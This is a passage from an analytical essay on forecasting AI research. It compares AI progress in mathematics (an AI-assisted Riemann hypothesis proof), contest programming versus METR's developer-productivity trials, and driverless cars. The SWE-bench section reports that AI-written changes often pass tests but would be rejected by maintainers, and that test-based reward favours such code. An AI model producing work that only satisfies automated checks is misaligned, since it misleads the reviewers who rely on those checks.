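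Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no article to explain it. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it. Understanding it is taking longer. A written version would be about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them and put this one last, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves. Alpöge thinks the proof will get much shorter, and 3SUM is an encouraging precedent, though a far smaller one.

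On the day of the release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and it had no Lean version. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

### Sixteen months

The Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months after the first gold medals, and the Riemann proof after 16. Counting from the 2024 silver medal adds another year. Chess programs, at their average pace, took 16 years to go from professional level to the level of the best human. The closest match among games is the last stage of progress in Go, where AlphaGo took 19 months to go from beating the European champion to beating the top-ranked player in the world.

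The gap between mathematics and chess is smaller in effective compute than in calendar time, but still large. Effective compute grows by a little over one order of magnitude a year, so 16 months is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with the 3.4 to 6.8 that the chess record implied for going from professional to best. The 1.5 figure covers only training, and companies can also let a model use far more computation on each problem, so it probably understates the computation behind these proofs.

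Neither the start nor the end of the 16 months matches the games exactly. A gold medallist is a very strong teenager who may know little of what professional mathematicians know, so the starting level is arguably below professional, which makes the short interval more surprising. The end point is less certain. Rybka's rating passed every human's, but mathematicians have no ratings, and solving a famous problem with an expert's help doesn't prove that an AI is better than the best of them. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have managed the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. OpenAI's October results are evidence on the other side, since most came from a single prompt. This evidence suggests that AI can now solve some problems that no person had solved, but it isn't yet clear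 whether it is better than the best mathematicians across the whole field.

Forecasters didn't expect it so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus's estimate for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz warns that many users don't update their forecasts often, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Aaronson recalls that at dinner the night before, someone asked him whether AI would need several more years.

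### Is mathematics the best guide to AI research?

The argument that mathematics is the best predictor starts from the fact that, unlike chess, it is research. Mathematicians look for things that nobody knows, need ideas, and can spend years on a project. Mathematics is also digital, like most of AI research, so an AI can do the work without a laboratory or a factory. And AI went from contest mathematics to research mathematics in little more than a year. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

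People had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the sign to watch for, so it wasn't a lucky pick. Yudkowsky thinks that until November it was reasonable to suspect that AI would solve whichever of the thousands of open problems happened to suit it, and that people would hear only about those.

Marcus's point about human guidance weakens this comparison less than it seems to. An AI that needs an expert's guidance hasn't automated the field, but AI companies employ many experts. If Claude can help them as it helped Alpöge, AI research could speed up a great deal well before full automation.

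The most serious reply is that a computer can check a proof but can't check a research direction in machine learning. Lean checked 17 million lines in about a day, and the result was final. A new training method can't be checked this way, because the result of a small experiment can change when the model gets bigger. The 3SUM result is a useful comparison, because much of what AI researchers do is also finding more efficient algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could prove that their algorithm is faster on every possible list of numbers, but no one can prove that a training method will produce a better model.

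Mathematicians had also already chosen the questions. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and Mathlib contained an exact statement of it before Claude began. So the November proofs are little better than chess as evidence of how well AI can choose what to investigate.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and that they lose this value once machines can produce them without understanding. This matters a great deal for mathematics but less for forecasting AI research, because a training method that nobody understands can still give a company a better model. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as people say of chess and Go, and AI companies would gladly accept that outcome in their own field.

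The reply about checking is strong, but the Riemann proof weakens it. Lean could check only the finished argument. When Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links, no program could have marked that suggestion right or wrong, and the two of them still had to build a great deal of mathematics on it before Lean could confirm anything. Claude nevertheless chose a good direction. So training on results that a computer can check seems to produce some judgement about steps it can't check. Proofs can't show whether that judgement carries over to machine learning. Programming is a better place to look, since AI researchers spend much of their time on it and a computer can check at least part of the work.

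## Did winning programming contests make AI good at software engineering?

AI became very good at programming contests before it was much help to experienced programmers. In February 2025, OpenAI reported a model that outperformed 99.8% of the competitors on a leading contest site. In an experiment over the next few months, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI. Fairly good evidence that AI was making such programmers faster appeared about a year after OpenAI's report.

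### From the middle of the field to first place

Codeforces is a website that runs live programming contests and rates its users with a system modelled on Elo ratings. Each problem describes a small task exactly and limits the time and memory a program may use. A contestant submits a program, and the site runs it on a set of tests and reports whether it passed. Developers can therefore train AI on old contest problems with reinforcement learning, as they do in mathematics.

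DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for a problem, threw away the 99% or so that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by what they output, and submitted no more than ten. DeepMind tested it on ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), an average of 54.3% of entrants did better than AlphaCode.

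OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, and its ratings rose quickly, as *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports.

| System | Year | Codeforces rating | Competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | 1238 | About 46% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | 2024 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 2024 | 2214 | 98% |
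| o3, early version | 2025 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The o1-ioi system needed rules that OpenAI's engineers had written for choosing among its many attempts. The o3 model did better without such rules. When its solution to a problem was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct and compared the two programs' answers on small cases, though nobody had programmed it to do this.

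AlphaCode and o3 are 1,486 points and a little over three years apart, which is about 470 points a year. Chess programs gained 43.

AI systems also entered the main international contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points there, close to the middle of the field. A year later, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

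The 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gave 139 university teams five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, which would have won the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last. The system could run its code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind's Gemini solved 10, which would have placed second. No human team solved one of these 10, which involved sending liquid through a network of ducts to fill several reservoirs as fast as possible, according to Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025).

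By the summer of 2026 AI was beating the best individuals as well. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that two of the problems took the system hours, and that an OpenAI researcher said its systems could not have solved most of the set six months earlier. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that in August an Nvidia model scored 535.4 at the IOI under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top human, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

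So AI went from the middle of the field to better than the best human contestants in about four and a half years.

### An experiment with 16 programmers

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran an experiment between February and June 2025 to find out whether AI helped with real work. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the project was ten years old with over 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

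The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours on average. For each one, the programmers forecast how long they would need with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

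METR defined the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The simple averages were 34% apart, but the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to the AI group, and METR used the programmers' own forecasts to correct for this.

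Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. METR also surveyed 34 economists, who predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted 38%.

METR's study had only sixteen participants, and they knew what METR was testing. But the slowdown persisted in most of METR's checks. It was similar for programmers who had used Cursor before and when METR measured time in other ways. Earlier trials had found that AI made programmers faster, by 56% in one case. The programmers in that trial had to write a very simple web server from scratch, which is much closer to a contest problem than to maintaining a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues think their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects.

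### Why contest skill didn't carry over

A contest problem has to include everything a contestant needs to know, but the requirements of an old project are mostly in the heads of the people who work on it. One programmer in the trial described a line of code that had to stay because an unusual case required it for compatibility with older versions. The model didn't know about the case, and the programmer found it very hard to explain. Another compared AI to a new contributor who didn't know where in the code a change should go.

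A contest program also starts from an empty file and rarely exceeds a few hundred lines, whereas in the trial AI had to change existing code. Programmers reported that it edited unrelated parts of large files, and one thought it introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big reorganisation of the code.

Someone then had to find those errors, whereas in a contest the site's tests check each answer and a wrong one usually brings only a small penalty. The programmers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of the programmers read every line the AI wrote, and more than half often had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings METR analysed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work when they were allowed to use it, and another 4% waiting for it.

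Unreliable AI answers hurt experts most because experts have less time to save. Suppose a programmer could do a task by hand in time *T*, and asking an AI and checking its answer takes time *c*. The answer is usable with probability *p*, and if it isn't, the programmer does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so AI saves time on average only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If asking and checking takes half an hour, a programmer who is new to the code and would need three hours by hand saves time if more than one in six answers is usable. An expert who would need only 45 minutes saves time only if more than two in three are usable.

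The trial's data fit this pattern. AI slowed programmers down more on the kinds of task they knew well. It could help a lot on unfamiliar tasks, and one programmer thought it had saved three hours on a tool he had never used.

The same formula suggests that a slowdown can quickly become a gain as the AI gets more accurate. With these invented numbers, an AI that is right half the time makes the expert 17% slower, because the expected time is 52.5 minutes instead of 45. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes the expert 13% faster.

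### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Software projects have automatic tests too, and AI developers use them to measure progress. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the real fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

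METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared these tests with human judgement. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for three of the projects. They didn't know which changes came from AI. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore rescaled the models' approval rates so that 68% counted as 100% and 34% as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which their changes passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the models' changes that passed.

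Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but had poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The newer Claude models had fewer serious faults. The approval rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many of the failures shifted from failing the tests to having only poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality.

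The AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions would fix many of the problems. It also found that the maintainers' approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. That finding would matter a great deal to a forecaster, but it depends on which models METR includes, and it is much weaker when only the best model of each period counts.

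Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works just as well. In their study, the maintainers found a wrongly rejected change for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

The gap between tests and human approval also affects training. Reinforcement learning on test results doesn't discourage clumsy code, because a clumsy change that passes gets full reward. This matters in a real project, where other people will have to read and alter the code for years, but not in a contest, where nobody needs the program once it has passed.

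Some of the problems poor code causes appear only later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

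### When did AI start to help?

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. AI cut the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. It cut the 47 new programmers' time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect.

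METR considers these figures very weak evidence, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose the programmer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI doesn't help, and one of these 20-hour tasks. AI would cut the total by nearly half, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves out the 20-hour task, the experiment will show no saving.

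METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI finished a task, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its data showed, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration". Others are more cautious. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as an established result. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This partly supports METR's view that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped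 most.

The programmers' reluctance to work without AI may not mean that it made them faster, even though turning down money is usually better evidence than an opinion. The programmers in the first experiment also liked using AI, and they believed it made them faster when it was slowing them down. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might well refuse to give up a tool that makes work easier but no quicker.

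Evidence from outside the experiments also suggests that coding agents improved around the end of 2025. In October 2025 Karpathy called the excitement about them exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was describing a sudden improvement, according to *AI Made Developers Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The code may have broken less often, but people were also starting to use the agent for other work, such as writing documents.

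By July 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) was arguing that AI had more than doubled the individual output of Anthropic's staff, based on how much code they produced. Some of his colleagues reject this conclusion.

The interval between near-top contest ratings and clear gains therefore depends on the standard of proof. OpenAI reported o3's rating in February 2025. If the testimony and usage data are accepted as proof, the gains came between December 2025 and June 2026, 10 to 16 months later, or after roughly 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If proof requires a randomised experiment on experienced programmers' own projects, METR still has no clear result 22 months after o3's rating was reported. For beginners and small new programs there may have been no delay, since the trials that found large gains on simple tasks came before o3.

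The shorter estimate seems more likely to be right. The bias in METR's second experiment probably made the gain look smaller than it was, and the returning programmers went from an estimated 19% slower with AI to an estimated 18% faster. But their enthusiasm is weak evidence, because the first experiment showed how wrong it could be.

### A contest and a job under one name

Making software engineers clearly more productive is much easier than doing their whole job. AI has passed the best humans at programming contests, but nobody has shown that it has passed the best software engineers, so software engineering has no crossing time.

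In a typical Claude Code session, according to Anthropic's data, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. About 30% of sessions by people in software jobs ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, for instance through passing tests, and most of the others succeeded at least in part. Claude did more per instruction for people who knew their subject, taking about 12 actions for an expert and five for a novice. Anthropic used its own model to classify all of this and left out sessions in which programs ran Claude without a person.

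Some AI research tasks, such as making a small model train faster, resemble programming contests because a computer can score the result. The record of programming suggests that AI will do very well at these tasks first. Researchers would then notice real help with their everyday work a year or so later, but would still make most of the decisions about what to try. This is faster than the 2025 trial alone would suggest, but slower than the contest results alone would suggest.

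The delay could be shorter in AI research, where much of the code is for experiments that a researcher runs a few times and then abandons. Upkeep matters less for such code than for a ten-year-old project, and there are fewer unwritten rules to break. Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help more with it. The code for a company's largest training runs is probably more like the projects in METR's trial, because many people depend on it and mistakes are expensive.

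It could also be longer, because research results are harder to check. A bug in a web browser eventually makes a page look wrong, but a bug in an experiment may only make a training method look slightly better than it is, and no existing tests would catch it. If a researcher has to repeat the experiment to check the AI's work, *c* in the formula above is high, and the AI must be much more reliable before it saves any time.

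METR's first trial also gives a reason to be cautious about the evidence that will come from AI companies. Its sixteen experienced participants misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points, and outside experts did worse. Researchers who say AI has made them twice as fast may be right, but a forecaster needs better evidence than the researchers' impressions.

AI was useful to programmers before it was reliable because they could discard its mistakes. An expert who rejects more than half of an AI's suggestions can still benefit from using it, as long as checking is quick and the mistakes do no harm before they are caught. A self-driving car, by contrast, has to get nearly everything right the first time.

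## Why did driverless cars take so much longer than expected?

Driverless cars took about six years to go from a faultless demonstration to a service open to the public in one area, and about six more to reach 13 areas. In programming, AI probably took 10 to 16 months to go from near-top contest results to clearly helping experienced programmers. People who expect AI to automate research slowly often have driverless cars in mind, so it matters what delayed the cars and whether the same causes would delay an AI that works inside a laboratory.

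### From the desert to 13 cities

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy traced the first demonstrations of driverless cars to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. The best-known milestones came later.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, holds a race across 142 miles of desert. No vehicle gets further than about seven miles |
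| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish a course through a mock town with other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes the company Waymo |
| About 2014 | Karpathy gets a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of the project's cars |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
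| 2026 | Waymo reaches 13 metropolitan areas, and California bars it from freeways |

The early fleet was small, and a trained person almost always sat ready to take over. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, put Google's fleet at 55 vehicles, which had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had 11 crashes. As late as 2019, only 400 approved people could use Waymo's trial in Phoenix, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *AGI Has Been Delayed*.

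Waymo's weekly rides then grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which estimated that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. By November 2026 Waymo was giving a little over half a million rides a week, so the number had roughly doubled in 19 months after growing 25-fold in the previous 23.

### Who expected them sooner?

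The best-known forecasts came from people who were selling the technology. Brooks lists several by Tesla's Elon Musk. In 2015 Musk predicted complete autonomy by 2017. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2019 he promised that in 2020 there would be a million cars that needed no attention from anyone inside. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had hoped his son wouldn't need a driving licence because driverless cars would be plentiful by 2020. By 2019 he was talking about a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

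Many experts were more cautious. Early in 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He lost them. Three of the people he asked worked on driverless cars and thought a 50% chance was far too high.

Christiano was less wrong than the lost bets suggest. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing it to 13 metropolitan areas. It had already reached ten by then, so it was at most about three years late for his deadline. The delay looks modest compared with what people who knew the field expected, though it is enormous compared with what Musk promised.

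### The long tail

Most minutes of driving are alike, so a car can handle them well long before it's safe. Once a system is nearly reliable, most of its remaining failures come from the *long tail*, the many rare situations such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each hardly ever happens, but there are so many that one of them happens quite often.

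Suppose a car can handle everything except 1,000 kinds of event, each of which occurs on average once in 10 million miles. Together they cause a failure about every 10,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers can fix a problem for good once a car has met it. After 10 million miles of testing, the cars will have met about 63% of the kinds, and the rest will cause a failure about every 27,000 miles. After another 10 million miles, failures will come about every 74,000 miles. The share of kinds not yet met after *m* million miles is e^(−*m*/10), so each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes another 23 million miles.

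Karpathy's "march of nines" is the rule that each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes equal work. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three of these steps in his five years there. Each step cuts the failure rate tenfold, which is fast progress by that measure. But a passenger can't see it, because a car that fails every 10,000 miles and one that fails every 100,000 miles will both almost certainly give a perfect ride.

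His rule gives a rough idea of how long the work should take. In 2019 Uber wanted its test cars to need human help only once every 13 miles, and Brooks reported that they were nowhere near that. Patel puts the average human driver at one mistake every 400,000 miles. The second figure is about 31,000 times the first, or four and a half nines. At two or three nines every five years, that is between 7 and 11 years of work. (Needing help is a milder failure than most human mistakes that anyone counts, so nobody should lean on the exact number.)

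Each extra nine of reliability may take the same amount of work, but it can take less time if the fleet drives more. At the pace of Google's early fleet, the 23 million miles in the example would have taken about a century. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover them in about six weeks. Real long tails are harder than the example because some events are far rarer than others, and the ones still to find are the rarest. Engineers also don't always fix a problem the first time they see it, as Waymo found on the freeways.

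### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A company also has to show that its car is safe, which can take longer than making it safe. Kalra and Paddock worked out how much driving this needs. If a car has probability *F* of a fatal failure in any mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, so

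*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*), which is very nearly 3/*F*.

The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *n* is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At the 2024 rate of about 1.20, the requirement falls to 250 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, so the company has only now reached the distance needed for the easiest version of the test. It doesn't report deaths as a separate category and says it hasn't driven enough to show a significant difference in them.

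The test is also hard for a safe car to pass. A car as safe as human drivers has, by design, a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has only a 22% chance. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if one person dies along the way, and to about 580 million if two do. A car five times as safe as human drivers would have an 87% chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

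Small safety improvements are impractical to demonstrate by test driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars they assumed, and more than 50 years for Waymo at its present pace.

All this assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, and the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer argues that this makes miles driven by earlier versions a doubtful guide to the current cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool several versions of a technology, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few to draw any conclusion.

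Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving before release, so the cars had to carry passengers before anyone knew how safe they were. Companies started small, kept people at the wheel for years, and looked at injuries first, since injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show they matched the human rate. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

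### Waymo's record in late 2026

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had on the same city streets, or about 180 instead of just over 1,000. Based on its figures, 3 crashes killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had 58. The biggest reduction was at junctions, with 15 injury crashes instead of 404. Rear-end collisions fell only by half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. These counts include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

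These are Waymo's own calculations, but America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found something similar. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The results for all crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

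The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the data that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive people, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The cars have passed the average driver on city streets, but nobody has measured them against the best drivers. The 49-year crossing time for chess was measured against the best players, so driving has no comparable crossing time yet.

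The benchmark also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and freeways are where it got into trouble. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, gives the sequence:

- In November 2025 Waymo opened freeway rides to the public.
- In May 2026 it stopped them, after cars drove into freeway construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix.
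- In late July the rides came back.
- On 5 November three cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.
- On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo says nobody was hurt and there was no collision. It then paused freeway rides everywhere and issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The second problem is a typical long-tail case. The first is harder to explain, because road works are common and Waymo had already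 tried to fix the problem.

### Ability and deployment

Driverless cars could be delayed because they couldn't drive well enough or because companies couldn't deploy them widely. Only the first kind of delay shows that driving was hard for AI, since deployment can lag for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Most of the delay before 2020 came from limits on the cars' ability to see the road and cope with rare events. Arizona put few legal obstacles in Waymo's way, yet Waymo didn't open its service there until 2020. Patel suggests that much of the decade went into building reliable perception and some common sense, which general AI models now provide. If he's right, moving AI into a new field today is more like moving a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because current models still make many mistakes.

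Hardware limited both what driverless cars could do and how many were deployed. A car has to react in a fraction of a second using an onboard computer, so its neural network has to be small. Patel guesses at tens of millions of parameters, which is tiny beside a modern language model. The rapid growth in effective compute therefore helped cars less than chatbots, and comparing their progress by calendar time makes driving look harder than it was. The vehicles are also expensive, and Karpathy thought in 2025 that Waymo ran few of them because they didn't yet pay for themselves. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

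Proving safety is mainly a deployment problem, since a car can be safe for years before anyone can demonstrate it. Most regulation is also a deployment problem. For example, California used to require a trained person at the wheel of every autonomous car on its roads, however well the car drove. Its freeway ban is an exception, because regulators were responding to something the cars couldn't do.

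Expanding from city to city has also been slow, but it's getting faster. Waymo took about six years to go from one metropolitan area to 13. In October 2026, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five cities in one week (Lambert, 2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so every new place still needs preparation.

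Even now, driverless cars can request more information from remote workers in uncertain situations. Karpathy suspects that these workers do more than passengers realise, and says that the companies have moved the person to "somewhere where you can't see them". Waymo replies that the car still does the driving, and that an independent audit supports this.

### Is driving a lower bound?

Brooks drew the strongest conclusion from driverless cars, arguing in 2019 that general AI can't arrive before fully driverless cars do, because an AI with a person's general abilities could drive. Urmson, an enthusiast, thought fully driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years. By Brooks's argument, general AI is at least that far away, and his own estimate was 2300.

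The first step is right, but Urmson's estimate doesn't support the second. He estimated how long car companies would need with the methods they had. If general AI arrived sooner by some other route, it could drive, so driverless cars would arrive early too. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that is excellent at one kind of work but very bad at driving. Claude and a mathematician finished their proof of the Riemann hypothesis five days after California's freeway ban took effect, and AI research doesn't require driving either.

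Brooks was right about the short term. He predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020, and there were none. But he expected that driverless cars would probably need changes to the roads, and Waymo has managed without them.

Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is large wherever failure does serious harm. He counts critical software among those fields, because one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that AI systems write code so fast that even a very rare catastrophic error would happen often. A human programmer might make one every seven years, but thousands of copies of an AI could do seven years of work in an afternoon.

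Christiano, who lost money on driverless cars, thinks people have learned too much from them. He argues that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance and is mostly about avoiding mistakes in rare moments. Software engineers can write tests and think again instead of making a long series of snap judgements, and exceptional moments in their work are more often chances to do something valuable than dangers to avoid. He did accept one general lesson, that the distance from "pretty good" to "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest. The software trials support both points. Programmers benefited from AI that was often wrong, but later than its contest scores suggested.

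The Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life* argues that the disagreement is about how an AI learns. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, while Waymo had to try each improvement on real streets, because some problems only appear there. For example, Waymo's cars once honked at one another in the middle of the night after crowding into a car park between rides. If AI research is like driving, each advance has to wait until people have widely used the previous one, and progress will take decades.

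But an AI company can start using its own model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for the public or a licence. The staff who use the model can report its faults to the people who build the next one. A failed experiment injures nobody, so the company can use a system too unreliable for any regulator to allow on a road. It also doesn't need to build a car for each copy of the model. Karpathy granted this point to Patel, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

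The speed of adoption fits this reply, since AI took over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development within a few months. Most of what delayed driverless cars after 2020 has no equivalent inside a company like Anthropic. The problems that delayed them before 2020 might have an equivalent, because a model that writes good code in a short test can still fail in rare ways that spoil weeks of work. Laboratories may also have to improve reliability slowly, from 99% to 99.9% and beyond.

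Even a delay as long as the one in driving might not change much. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply to the interview, accepts that such obstacles slow progress but argues that ten years is still not very long and that a gradual transition leads to the same outcome.

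## Which parts of machine learning research resemble games, and which resemble driving?

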